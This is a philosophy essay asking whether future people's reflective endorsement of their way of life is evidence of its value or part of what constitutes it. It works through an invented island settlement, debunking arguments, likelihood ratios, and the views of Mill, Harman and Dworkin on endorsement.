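# Endorsement by Future People: Evidence That a Future Is Good, or Part of What Makes It Good

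## Two roles for the endorsement of future people

A person endorses their life, their values or their society if, on reflection, they approve of it. Someone who is content with their life but has never thought about it does not endorse it. The endorsement of future people raises a particular difficulty, because whoever founds a state or writes a curriculum that lasts for generations affects both how later people live and what they approve of. Those people may approve of their world because it is good, because someone arranged for them to approve of it, or for both reasons.

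Philosophers also disagree about what future people's endorsement would contribute even if nothing were wrong with it. On the evidential view, endorsement matters only as a sign of value that would exist without it. On the constitutive view, endorsement is part or all of what makes a life or a future good. On hybrid views, value depends on both endorsement and objective merit, the goodness a way of life has whether or not anyone endorses it.

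### An invented settlement

Suppose several hundred founders settle a remote island and plan how their descendants will live. The plan is for them to farm in common, own little, marry late and spend much of each week singing in choirs. The founders also plan how every child will be raised. A century later, 95% of the adults born on the island say, after thinking it over, that their way of life is good.

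The case has three versions, which differ only in the upbringing. In the Open version, children meet people who live quite differently, spend a year abroad at eighteen, and may leave for good with a share of the island's money. In the Steered version, schools teach only the island's way of life, but adults are free to read foreign books, question visitors and compare ways of life. In the Engineered version, the founders chose every part of the upbringing solely for whether it raised later approval. If they had chosen private farms, early marriage and silence instead, the same method would still have led 95 in 100 to approve. Endorsement of this kind is manufactured, meaning that it comes from a process that aims to produce it and would do so whatever the merits of what is endorsed.

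The Engineered version has a literary precedent in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), in which a state hatchery conditions embryos who will work in the tropics to dread cold, and later training brings their minds to "endorse the judgment of their bodies".

As described, the island's way of life could be excellent in all three versions or poor in all three. A visitor who had seen only the survey could not tell which version of the island she was on.

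### The thermometer and the election

A thermometer reading is evidence of a patient's fever, and the fever would be the same if the thermometer were broken or absent. Votes in an election, by contrast, determine who wins. Before anyone votes, there is no fact about who has won for the votes to report. Clerks can miscount the votes, but the votes themselves cannot be wrong about who won in the way that a thermometer reading can be wrong about a fever.

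On the evidential view, the endorsement of 95 in 100 islanders is evidence that their lives go well, and it is only as strong as endorsement is reliable. On the constitutive view, the islanders' lives go well at least partly because the islanders endorse them. One kind of hybrid view requires both endorsement and some independent qualification, much as a town that elects its medical officer from among qualified doctors requires the winner to have both a medical degree and enough votes.

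We cannot tell from people's endorsement alone whether it is evidence that their future is good or part of what makes it good. A poll and an election can put the same question to the same people in the same week, but only the election decides who takes office. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If the poll was faulty, we have lost a source of information and can look for another. If the election was rigged, there may be no winner at all. If engineered approval is like the faulty poll, island life is as good or as bad as it ever was, and the visitor just knows less about it than she thought. If it is like the rigged election, some of the value she thought was there may be missing.

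The contrast comes from a question in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro tells Socrates that piety is whatever the gods love. Socrates objects that the gods disagree, so the same act would be both pious and impious. They amend the definition to what *all* the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

Euthyphro chooses the first answer, that the gods love pious things because those things are pious. Socrates shows that this contradicts his definition of piety as what is dear to the gods. A thing is dear to the gods because they love it, just as a thing is in the state of being carried because someone carries it. If "pious" and "dear to the gods" meant the same, one could swap the words in Euthyphro's answer, and the gods would then love things because the gods love them, which nobody in the conversation accepts.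 Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has given him "an attribute only, and not the essence" of piety.

Socrates grants, for the sake of argument, that all the gods love what is pious and hate what is not, and his question is still open. On the island, a perfect match between endorsement and good lives would likewise leave open whether people endorse their lives because those lives are good or the lives are good because people endorse them. Socrates' argument also depends on Euthyphro's concession. It does not refute someone who insists that the love of the gods *makes* things pious, although that person must then explain why the gods love one thing and not another. Similarly, the argument does not refute the constitutive view of endorsement, but that view must explain why people endorse one life and not another. The island differs from Plato's case in that the founders designed both the way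 of life and the people who would judge it, whereas nobody brought up Plato's gods to love piety. On the Engineered island, this common origin is enough to explain why the way of life and the people's judgments fit together.

Philosophers have recently asked a similar question about value in general. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova describes evaluative realism as the view that what is valuable is valuable whether or not anyone values it. Antirealists hold that people's values determine what is valuable, and so, she writes, they need not worry about where those values came from. These positions do not correspond neatly to the two views of endorsement, because a realist about value can also hold a constitutive view of what makes lives good. Such a realist thinks that a life goes better when the person living it endorses it, and that this is true whether or not anyone values endorsement.

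### What people endorse, and what they consent to

An islander can endorse her own life, her values or the whole society without endorsing the others. A beekeeper may be glad of her life with the bees but think the island is unjust to people who cannot sing. Her brother may admire the island but regret his own part in it. A third islander may stand by the values she grew up with but admit that she has never lived up to them.

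These differences affect what the approval could be evidence of. The beekeeper knows a good deal about how her own life feels, and much less about how the island treats several thousand other people. Approval of one's own values is a stranger case, because people have to use some of their values to judge the rest. On the Engineered island, the same upbringing produced both the values people judge by and the values they are judging. A survey question such as "is ours a good way to live?" doesn't distinguish these kinds of approval, so the 95 in 100 who say yes could mean that they like their lives, share the founders' ideals, or think the arrangement fair.

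Endorsement also differs from consent, because to endorse something is to evaluate it, whereas to consent is to authorize someone. Dougherty explains in *Consent* that permissive consent releases people from duties. A patient who consents to an operation makes it permissible for the surgeon to cut, even if the patient dreads the operation and dislikes the surgeon.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, criticizes a well-known argument for confusing approval of a government with consent to it. The argument, which goes back to David Hume, denies that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. Outlaws and spies live in a country too, and it seems ludicrous to suppose that they consent to a government they are working against. Simmons replies that this treats consent as an attitude. An outlaw disapproves of the government, so he does not consent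 in what Simmons calls the attitudinal sense. But he may still have consented in the occurrence sense, by performing an act that accords someone else a right, just as a person can make a binding promise without intending to keep it. Simmons holds that only the act bears on political obligation.

Endorsement is an attitude of approval. Even if the islanders strongly approve of the founders' plan, they did not authorize it, because none of them existed when the founders made it. An islander can think that her life is very good and also that nobody had the right to design her for it.

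Adults in the Open version can leave and most of them stay, but philosophers disagree about whether staying supplies the missing consent. In the *Crito*, Plato has the laws of Athens argue that any Athenian who dislikes the city may take his property and go, so whoever remains has in effect agreed to obey. The philosopher Joseph Tussman accepted a modern form of this argument, holding that staying counts as consent if residents understand what staying means and have a real alternative, even an unpleasant one. Simmons doubts it. On his account, silence is a sign of consent only if dissent is not unreasonably difficult and does not harm the dissenter too much. Hume had compared the poor peasant who stays in his country to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave the captain's command only by leaping into the sea. A state could pay the peasant's fare, but Simmons points out that most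 people treasure their home, family and friends above all, and they cannot take these with them.

The same holds for the island. Leavers receive a share of the money, but it can't make up for everything they lose by leaving. Some of those who remain will have stayed for their mothers, and others may have come to want only what the island offers, which philosophers call adaptive preference. So the number who stay is poor evidence of consent, and not very good evidence of endorsement either.

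### Debunking and undercutting

A visitor who learns how the Engineered islanders came to approve of their lives will probably trust their approval less. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of the reasoning behind such a reaction. For a person S, a belief that p and a process X, it runs:

- Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
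- Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

An off-track process is one that does not track the truth. Kahane's example is a person who decides whether to believe something by flipping a coin. How the coin lands has no connection with whether the belief is true, so once she realizes how she came to hold the belief, she is no longer justified in holding it. An entirely predictable process can be just as off-track. Kahane also describes a doting mother who thinks that whatever her son does is admirable, and who would think so even if he had done the opposite.

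The causal premise requires the off-track process to explain the belief so fully that processes that do track the truth contribute nothing. Finding a cause unrelated to the belief's truth is not enough, because every belief has such causes. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musical, which doesn't discredit relativity. It is also not enough that a belief began in an off-track process. One conjecture is that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if that were correct, Marx might have gone on to find good reasons for those views, and those reasons might have sustained them.

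Kahane's schema is about beliefs and endorsement is an attitude, so the natural way to apply the schema to the island is to target a belief that goes with the attitude. There are two candidates. An islander believes that her way of life is good. A visitor who has read the survey infers that it is good from the fact that so many islanders think so. On the Engineered island, both beliefs are vulnerable to debunking if we assume that there is a truth about value independent of anyone's attitudes, an assumption Kahane thinks debunking arguments need. The islander is in the same position as the doting mother. The visitor is in the same position as a pollster in Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, who asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote, hears 87% of them answer "Republican", and concludes that roughly 87% of Texans will vote that way. The pollster then learns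 that his respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin.

What the pollster has learned removes his reason for his belief about the vote, but it gives him no reason to think that Texas will vote Democrat. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of consideration an undercutting defeater, in contrast to a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the opposite. His example in *Justification and Defeat* is an object that looks red. If the object is under red lights, which can make things look red when they are not, its look no longer supports the belief that it is red, but the lights are no evidence that it is some other colour. As McGrath puts it, rebutters count against the proposition itself, and undercutters against the connection between the proposition and its ground. Sturgeon disputes Pollock's explanation of how undercutting works, but not the verdict on the poll.

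On the island, a locked ward full of despairing people whom the survey missed would be a rebutting defeater. The founders' manual of upbringing is an undercutting defeater. Suppose a visitor thought the chances that the island is a good place were even, then became nearly certain after seeing the survey. When she reads the manual, she should go back to about even, not conclude that the island is a bad place. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" because they can show that someone is not justified in believing p, but on their own do nothing to show that p is false. He adds that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking. This may apply to foreigners who find the island's life absurd, since they also had an upbringing that could explain their view.

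This does not mean that every upbringing can serve as a premise. Vavova discusses Sharon Street's contrast between learning a fact about an American president at school, from teachers who are trying to pass on truths, and acquiring the same belief from a careless hypnotist, who is not. Street draws from this the principle that we can rationally keep a belief only if we have a good reason to think it true that does not depend on what is in question. Vavova accepts the contrast but rejects the principle because it would also make beliefs based on perception irrational, since nobody can show that the senses are reliable without relying on them at some point.

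So it is no objection to the Steered islanders that they cannot check their schooling from a neutral standpoint. A good history teacher also teaches one answer. Whether their schooling was off track depends a good deal on whether the founders chose this way of life because they rightly judged it better than others, or because it happened to be theirs. It also depends on what the adults did with their freedom to compare, since an islander who has read and weighed the foreign books may now hold her view for reasons her teachers never gave her. A critic has a more definite objection to the Engineered island, which is that the same nurseries would have produced equally sincere admirers of silence.

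## The evidential view: endorsement as a sign of value

The critic's objection to the Engineered islanders matters only if approval is normally some evidence of a future's value. Defenders of the evidential view think it is good evidence, much as a thermometer reading is for a doctor.

### Knowing a way of life from within

A visitor to the island can hear the choirs and find them lovely or tedious, but she doesn't know what it is like to sing the same part beside the same people for thirty years, or whether owning little feels like freedom or poverty. An islander knows these things, and others about her daily life that no visitor would think to ask about. If 95 in 100 people with this knowledge approve of their way of life after thinking it over, the visitor has learned something she could hardly have found out for herself.

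John Stuart Mill relied on this kind of evidence in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. G. E. Moore objected that "visible" means able to be seen, whereas "desirable" means worthy of desire, and people desire plenty of things that aren't worth having. The objection is serious if Mill meant to define the desirable as whatever people desire. But Mill calls desire "evidence", and evidence can mislead, so he may be claiming only that if nobody had ever wanted happiness, we would have no grounds for thinking it worth wanting.

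Mill also held that we should consult competent judges, people who have experienced both of the pleasures being compared. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, then that pleasure is the more desirable. A fool who disagrees with Socrates about how to live is not a competent judge, because he knows only his own side of the question. Mill was comparing pleasures, not whole societies, but his test applies fairly well to the island. The adults in the Open version come closest to being competent judges, since they grew up on the island and then spent a year elsewhere. The Engineered islanders and the visitor each know only their own side, so neither their enthusiasm for communal farming nor her distaste for it is a competent verdict.

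Mill added that there can be no appeal from the judges' verdict, and that the majority must decide where they differ. Some readers therefore interpret him constitutively, so that the judges' preference is what *makes* one pleasure better than another. On the evidential reading, there is no appeal because no one is better placed to judge. The two readings have different implications if the judges share a flaw. Suppose that every competent judge of card games and poetry went to a school that taught contempt for cards. They could all be wrong about cards on the evidential reading, but not on the constitutive reading unless Mill found a reason to disqualify them.

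### Barnes on the testimony of disabled people

People often explain away favourable reports about lives they pity. Most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people estimate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026). Some philosophers and psychologists attribute these reports to adaptation. People who become disabled may get used to discomfort, compare themselves with different people and set themselves new goals. This raises the suspicion that they are like Aesop's fox, who decided that the grapes he could not reach were sour.

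In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2016) argues inductively against dismissing disabled people's testimony in this way. Majorities have often discounted what marginalized groups said about their own well-being, as they did with gay people in the 1950s, and have often been wrong. These errors harmed people who were already vulnerable. Non-disabled people also have a poor record of predicting how satisfied disabled people are. Barnes claims that anyone who thinks disability activists are systematically mistaken needs a very good reason, and that a feeling that disability is obviously bad isn't good enough, though she doesn't claim that the activists are infallible.

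Whether "adaptive preference" supplies a better reason depends on what the phrase means. Martha Nussbaum calls a preference adaptive if it is for a suboptimal option. Barnes points out that nobody can apply this account to disabled people without first assuming that disability is bad for them, which is the matter in dispute. Jon Elster instead defines adaptive preferences by how they arise, as when the fox unreflectively turned against the grapes because he couldn't get them. A critic who relies on Elster has to show that this process was at work, but need not assume anything about how good the unavailable option is.

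The founders' manual is independent evidence of the kind Barnes demands. A visitor can learn from it how the Engineered islanders came to approve of their lives, without first assuming that those lives are poor. If she had no manual and concluded that the islanders must have been indoctrinated just because the island was strange, she would be making the mistake Barnes warns against.

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, shares Barnes's worry about quick dismissals but thinks that lived experience supports some claims better than others. A woman deaf from birth is well placed to report that she is happy and values being deaf, but less well placed to report that she would have been no better off hearing, because she has never heard anything. Marsh applies the same standard to himself. He feels confident that he is happier as a philosopher in Minnesota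 than he would have been as a lawyer in Australia, but he concedes that he probably doesn't know this. A hearing man who is sure that he would have been less happy deaf is no better informed, so Mill's requirement that judges know both sides disqualifies many people besides the fool.

Marsh also doubts that Barnes can apply her induction to every minority. He imagines hermits, with no moral reason for their solitude, who insist that lacking any capacity or desire for relationships is just a way of being different. Many people would disbelieve them but would struggle to find an argument that the hermits should accept. The hermits could reply that outsiders have misjudged minorities before. On the other hand, Marsh thinks it inconsistent to cite adaptation as a reason to doubt only disabled people's reports, because the same psychological processes operate in everyone. A visitor who attributes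 the islanders' contentment to habit should also wonder whether habit explains her own contentment at home.

If testimony counts as evidence, unfavorable testimony counts too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2023 review by Avram Hiller found that disabled people in most studies rate their well-being somewhat lower than others do, and much lower with certain disabilities, although there is strong evidence that most of them lead good lives. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, whose bones break easily, and who does not hate her life but does hate her disability. An islander could likewise approve of her life and still give strong evidence against the late marriages.

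### Measuring the force of endorsement

The visitor needs some way to decide how far the survey should change her mind. She can ask how probable this much approval would be if the way of life were good, and how probable it would be if it were not, and divide the first figure by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. To update her view, she multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio:

odds after the survey = odds before the survey × P(approval, if good) ÷ P(approval, if not good)

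Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, that the way of life is good. The figures below are invented to suit the three upbringings, and "approval" means the survey result as a whole.

| Version | P(approval, if good) | P(approval, if not good) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the way of life is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Steered | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.25 | about 0.56 |
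| Engineered | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.50 |

People in the Open version have seen other places and would often reject a bad way of life, so their approval is three times as likely if their way of life is good as if it is bad. The visitor's odds that it is good rise from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. In the Steered version, schooling would usually produce approval even of a bad way of life, so her probability rises only to about 0.56. In the Engineered version, approval is most likely, but her probability stays at 0.5 because approval would be just as likely if the way of life were bad. The strength of the evidence depends on how much less likely approval would have been if the way of life had been bad.

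She would also learn nothing if the islanders withheld their approval, because on the Engineered figures the probability of that is 0.02 whether their way of life is good or bad. A visitor who dismisses their approval as a result of training, but takes their discontent as evidence that life is bad, must believe that the training fails more often when life is bad. In that case the two probabilities should differ, and the islanders' approval is some evidence that their way of life is good.

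The Open figures also depend on the survey including people who left. If it reaches only those who stayed, a bad way of life could score well because everyone who disliked it has moved abroad. Kahane mentions a similar filter in philosophy, which Mulgan had pointed out. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give its user whatever experiences she liked, and philosophers widely agree that this thought experiment refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of them become professional philosophers.

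An observer usually will not know how people were brought up. Suppose the visitor thinks beforehand that the Open and Engineered versions are equally likely, and that both are equally likely to have a good way of life. Averaging the figures for the two versions gives approval a probability of 0.94 if the way of life is good and 0.64 if it is not. Her probability that it is good rises to 0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.64), or about 0.59.

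This is lower than 0.625, the midpoint between 0.75 and 0.5, because approval is itself a sign of engineering. Before the visitor knows whether the way of life is good, approval has a probability of 0.6 in the Open version and 0.98 in the Engineered one. After seeing approval, she should think it about 62% likely that she is on the Engineered island. An even chance of engineering therefore reduces the survey's effect by well over half, since her probability that the way of life is good rises by 0.09 instead of 0.25.

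Asking more people doesn't help either. Ten witnesses who had made up their minds separately, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would together raise even odds to 59,049 to 1. An Engineered islander has a ratio of 1, so a million of their answers would leave the visitor's odds unchanged. Those answers wouldn't be independent, because the islanders were all brought up from one manual, but even taken together they are exactly as probable on a bad island as on a good one.

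As Kahane reports, Derek Parfit reasoned in the same way about our attitudes to time, such as preferring a large pain in the past to a smaller one in the future. If evolution would have given us all this attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we share it is no reason to think it justified.

### What debunking removes and what it leaves

On the evidential view, a successful debunking argument brings the likelihood ratio of the islanders' approval to 1. It doesn't change how good their way of life is, or the other evidence about it. The visitor can still check how many infants die, how many adults live with untreated pain, and whether friends look after one another in old age. If what she finds is four times as likely on a good island as on a bad one, her probability that the island is good rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though she has read the manual. If she finds hunger and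 infected sores instead, it falls below 0.5.

Some of this other evidence may have the same defect as the survey. Nurseries that train people to approve of their lives might also train them not to complain of pain. The visitor could then learn no more from the clinic's complaints book than from the survey, though she could still learn something from the clinic's X-rays.

The visitor can also believe much of what the islanders tell her about their lives while disregarding their overall verdict on those lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that disabled people's testimony often describes how they go about their lives more than how satisfied they are. Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed, wrote of running a psychotherapy practice, planting a garden and taking her blender out to dinner with friends. An Engineered islander could give an equally detailed account of her week.

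Other value judgments have less independent support. Parfit thought that when evolution explains a shared attitude, it is still an open question whether the attitude is justified. Kahane thinks this understates the force of debunking when only intuition could support the belief. Hospital records can help show whether the islanders are healthy, but no record could show that choral singing is worth so much of a person's life for its own sake. If the islanders' sense that it is worthwhile was the only reason to believe this, then debunking that sense also removes the only reason to look for a better justification.

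The scope of the debunking argument also depends on what makes a life good. According to hedonism, only the quality of people's experience matters. If the founders secured approval by making people enjoy their days, the enjoyment would still be real, so a hedonist could treat approval as a sign of something valuable. For the Engineered figures, we assume instead that the founders' method would produce approval whether or not life was good, which for a hedonist means that people would approve even of days they did not enjoy.

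### Gladness after the fact

Approval can be poor evidence even if nobody manufactured it and the person is thinking clearly. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realizes that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. This inference seems sound. But a fourteen-year-old could argue in the same way that she should have a baby now, because she will love the child and be glad she had it. She may well be right that she will be glad, but she should still wait.

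Harman sets aside cases in which the later gladness would be unreasonable, such as when someone takes a drug that makes her happy with terrible choices. The young mother, by contrast, may know that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and still be reasonable in not wishing that she had.

Harman suggests that the inference appears to rest on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the matter, she should prefer it now. A parallel principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth doesn't change over time. But it can be reasonable to prefer a worse outcome because it contains someone we love, and we come to love different people over time. The mother's love makes her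 preference reasonable once the child exists, but she has no such love to justify it beforehand.

Suppose instead that the girl waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties. She will be glad of that too, since otherwise she would never have had Tommy. If she would be equally likely to be glad after a good choice and after a bad one, her gladness is no evidence that she chose well (its likelihood ratio is 1). Harman thinks this symmetry does not fully explain the mistake, because someone might infer from it that both choices are reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen is not reasonable.

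Comparing how *strongly* a person would be glad of each choice is no better a guide to what she should do. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is barely managing. Mary shouldn't have a fifth, even though she would be more strongly glad of that choice. She would love the child and find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas without it she would feel only the milder satisfaction of having been prudent.

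Harman's most contested example concerns parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decline, they will probably be glad later, because they will love the person their child has become. Harman argues that they should choose the implant anyway. She relies on the controversial claim that it is worse to be deaf, which Barnes disputes. Harman accepts that deaf adults can be entirely reasonable in preferring the lives that made them who they are, but she thinks it is a mistake to infer from that preference that deafness is best for the next baby.

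Later gladness is still often good evidence. In the case of the paper, things will go better if she works, which explains both why she will be glad and why she should work. Harman calls such gladness "genuinely indicative" of what to do. It does not support the conclusion if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Harman also denies that she is committed to saying that gladness ever makes a choice right. She treats it as a reason to *think* the choice right, which fits the evidential view.

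The last two of these defeaters apply even to the Open version. If the visitor asks an Open islander whether she is glad she grew up there, she will think of her husband and her oldest friends. She would probably have been just as glad of a different childhood, because she would then have had a different husband and different friends to think of. A ratio of 3 may be about right for the question "is this a good way to live?", but the visitor should expect a ratio much nearer to 1 for "are you glad you grew up here?"

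People with experience can still be useful witnesses despite this. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on testimony about its value. She discusses the objection that such testimony will be unreliable because parents will think about how glad they are that their children exist. A careful listener would ask a parent how having children affected her sleep and friendships, as well as whether she would do it again.

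### Does the view ignore what people think of their own lives?

Ruth and Ines are islanders with equally good health, work and friendships. Ines thinks her life is worthwhile, but Ruth judges that she has wasted hers. On the evidential view, Ruth's judgment is a sign that something may be wrong, but someone who already knew every other relevant fact would learn nothing more from it. Critics think that Ruth's life goes worse just because she does not endorse it, and that the evidential view treats her opinion of her own life only as evidence of how well it is going.

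Objectivists such as Richard Arneson, who hold that things can be good for a person whatever her attitude towards them, can reply that two such lives will rarely be equal in other respects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, objective lists of what makes a life go well often include happiness or satisfaction. If Ruth is miserable, she already lacks something on the list. This reply is compatible with the evidential view if "satisfaction" means a pleasant feeling. But if it means the judgment that one's life is good, endorsement is part of the good, and the objectivist has given up the evidential view.

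Ruth's judgment is also strong evidence that the visitor has overlooked something. Ruth may have had a gift for mathematics that nobody on the island could teach. In practice the visitor will never rule out every such possibility, so she has reason to take Ruth very seriously. Ruth herself may want to be told if she is mistaken. If someone asks an old friend whether she has wasted her life, the answer "you have if you think you have" doesn't help her.

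Treating people's verdicts as final carries a further danger, which Jessica Begon describes in *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018). Pervasive mistrust of underrepresented groups is a serious injustice, but people also adapt to mistreatment and deprivation and claim to be satisfied. If others take such claims at face value, the injustice they suffer may continue unnoticed. An objectivist can believe people about how they live and still doubt that their contentment shows they have been treated fairly. She need not conclude that anyone may overrule them, since whether a life is good and who may interfere with it are separate questions.

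These replies do not answer every version of the case. Suppose that Ruth is cheerful, that the visitor has missed nothing, and that Ruth still rejects her life on reflection. The objectivist must then hold that her rejection does not make her life any less good. Anyone who disagrees has a reason to think that endorsement is part of the good, but must also decide whether an Engineered neighbour's approval of her own life makes that life better.

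## The constitutive view: endorsement as part of the good

Ruth is cheerful and lacks nothing that Ines has, but on reflection she rejects her life. Someone who thinks her life goes worse for that reason alone may hold one of two strong views. One is that endorsement is necessary for value, so nothing in Ruth's life makes it better in itself unless she endorses it. The other is that endorsement is sufficient, so a life is good for anyone who approves of it. Someone can accept one view and reject the other. Ruth's case can't show that endorsement is sufficient, because she doesn't endorse her life. Testing that claim requires someone who endorses a life with nothing else to recommend it, as an Engineered islander might.

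### Subjectivism about well-being

Subjectivists about well-being think that the right attitude toward something is enough to make it good for a person. The simplest subjectivist theory is the desire-fulfillment theory. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, states it as the claim that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. Most of its supporters add that people benefit more when the desire is stronger. Endorsing one's life is a broader attitude than most desires, and it is closer to what social scientists call life satisfaction. But *Life satisfaction and its discontents* argues that life satisfaction theories of well-being are a type of desire theory that counts only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole.

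According to Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, subjectivists hold that something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. This is a stronger claim than that people's desires match what is good for them. If a kindly god made everyone want only what was already good for them, wanting something would be a sufficient condition of its being good, but the desire would only indicate that it was good, as an accurate thermometer indicates the temperature.

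Sobel restricts subjectivism to attitudes that cannot be true or false and that a rational person could lack. If an islander's endorsement were just the belief that her life is good, and her life were good just because she believed it, her belief would be about nothing but itself. So a subjectivist has to treat endorsement as something like favouring a life, rather than as a judgment that could be correct.

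People sometimes want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. He also imagines not wanting pineapple, though he would love it if he tasted it. The most influential subjectivists therefore count the attitudes people would have under better conditions, usually if they knew what each option would be like. This is a form of idealization, and Sobel thinks Mill's test of competent judges helped inspire it.

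Better information does not remove every strange result. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose only desire is to count blades of grass. If he would still want this after learning about the alternatives, subjectivists must say that counting grass is the best life for him, and Rawls accepted that it was the man's good. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026), a study of how Arneson's views changed, describes a harder case that helped persuade him to abandon subjectivism. Injustice might damage someone so badly that she would wholeheartedly endorse her meagre ambitions even with full information and a clear head. Arneson conceded that a subjectivist would have to call her life good and choiceworthy.

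Subjectivists can fairly reply that a professorship the grass counter didn't want would do nothing for him. They can also say that whoever damaged the woman wronged her, whatever she now wants. But this doesn't help determine whether her life is good, and it is hard to believe that the injury made a poor life good by making her content with it.

### Dworkin's additive and constitutive views

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that endorsement is necessary. He contrasted two views of how it contributes to a life. On the additive view, a person's achievements, experiences and relationships have value whether or not she endorses them, and her endorsement adds some more. On what he called the constitutive view, no component of a life makes that life better, except as a means to something else, unless the person living it endorses that component. This is the endorsement constraint. (Dworkin's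 "constitutive" is narrower than the sense used so far, since endorsement has some value of its own on the additive view too.)

Dworkin's example is a misanthrope whom other people love but who regards their love as worthless. On the additive view, being loved makes the misanthrope's life better, and welcoming that love would make it better still. Dworkin thinks the love does not make his life any better.

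Say singing in the choir is worth 10 units to an islander, apart from her opinion of it, and on the additive view endorsing it adds another 3. Ines endorses singing and Ruth thinks it worthless. On the additive view, Ines gets 13 units from the choir and Ruth gets 10. On Dworkin's view, Ines gets 10 and Ruth gets nothing. If Ruth stopped singing and the founders forced her back into the choir, they would improve her life on the additive view, but not on Dworkin's view while she still thought singing worthless. Will Kymlicka similarly says that a person's life goes better only if she leads it "from the inside", according to her own beliefs about value.

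Dworkin does not think endorsement is sufficient. As Clayton (2002) explains in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, he thinks the quality of people's goals also contributes to the success of their lives. Playing the piano well might improve the life of someone who accepts its value, but being a couch potato might not improve someone's life even if they think highly of it. Dworkin's view is therefore a hybrid as well as a constitutive one. It also avoids the subjectivist's difficulty about belief, because the pianist's conviction that playing is worthwhile can be about the merits of playing.

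Dworkin bases the constraint on his challenge model, which holds that living well means responding in the right way to the right challenge. The performance matters as well as the result, and a person's motives affect the quality of the performance. People have what Dworkin calls ethical integrity when they live as they do because they are convinced that their life is appropriate in its central features and that no other life open to them would be plainly better. He thinks that people without ethical integrity get no benefit from their activities, however well they pursue them.

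Clayton distinguishes this from another good that Dworkin recognizes, working out for oneself what makes life valuable. A boy whose parents force him to take piano lessons may later accept that the lessons made his life better, and so identify with a part of his life he did not choose. Many Steered islanders likewise stand by a way of life that the founders picked. So the endorsement constraint alone does not prohibit a government from promoting better ways of living. Clayton points out that a critic of Dworkin could accept the challenge model and try to show that subsidies would lead people to replace worthless goals with new ones they would come to identify with.

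Integrity is also a doubtful basis for a case against coercion. Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, points out that in ordinary usage other people's actions cannot directly compromise a person's integrity. If soldiers drag a monk out of his monastery and put him to work in a shop, they wrong him, but he may have as much integrity as before. Dworkin could reply that he defines ethical integrity more broadly, so that a person lacks it if she isn't living the life she believes in. That protects the argument, but then he can't rely on people's usual admiration for integrity to show that a life without it has failed.

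### Goods that leave a person cold

Another motivation for the constraint does not depend on the challenge model. Peter Railton wrote that what is valuable for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational or aware. Railton thought that denying this would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, illustrates the idea with Samia, a newspaper writer. Writing gives Samia no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and seems to her to have no value apart from her pay. Hawkins says that once we know this, it is very hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia, now and as she is. Hawkins suggests that something is good in itself for a person at a certain time only if the person responds positively to it at that time or has a continuing positive attitude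 towards it. If the person is unaware of it, it must be true that she would have responded positively had she known. Hawkins presents this only as a necessary condition.

Samia's case supports a weaker claim than Dworkin's endorsement constraint. She lacks enjoyment, happiness and approval all at once, so we can't tell from her case which of these is indispensable. Hawkins deliberately counts pleasant feelings as positive responses, alongside favourable judgments. If Ruth enjoys singing but thinks it a waste of time, singing passes Hawkins's test but fails Dworkin's. A defender of the constraint needs to explain why Ruth's considered opinion should count for more than her enjoyment, and the idea that a person's good must engage her doesn't explain why.

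Railton's wording also leaves open whether the actual person must find the thing attractive. Suppose that a fully informed version of a woman would want her to study quantum physics, but the actual woman has no interest in it. James Griffin answers that studying physics does not benefit her until she actually wants to do it. His answer fits the thought about alienation better than an appeal to what she would want if she knew more, because she would not enjoy studying physics even if a better-informed version of her would.

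Hawkins does not argue directly that a person's good must engage that person. She says that philosophers' intuitions about this seem irreconcilably divided. Critics' examples against the endorsement constraint are therefore unlikely to convince everyone, although they do show what its defenders have to accept.

### Samantha's poem

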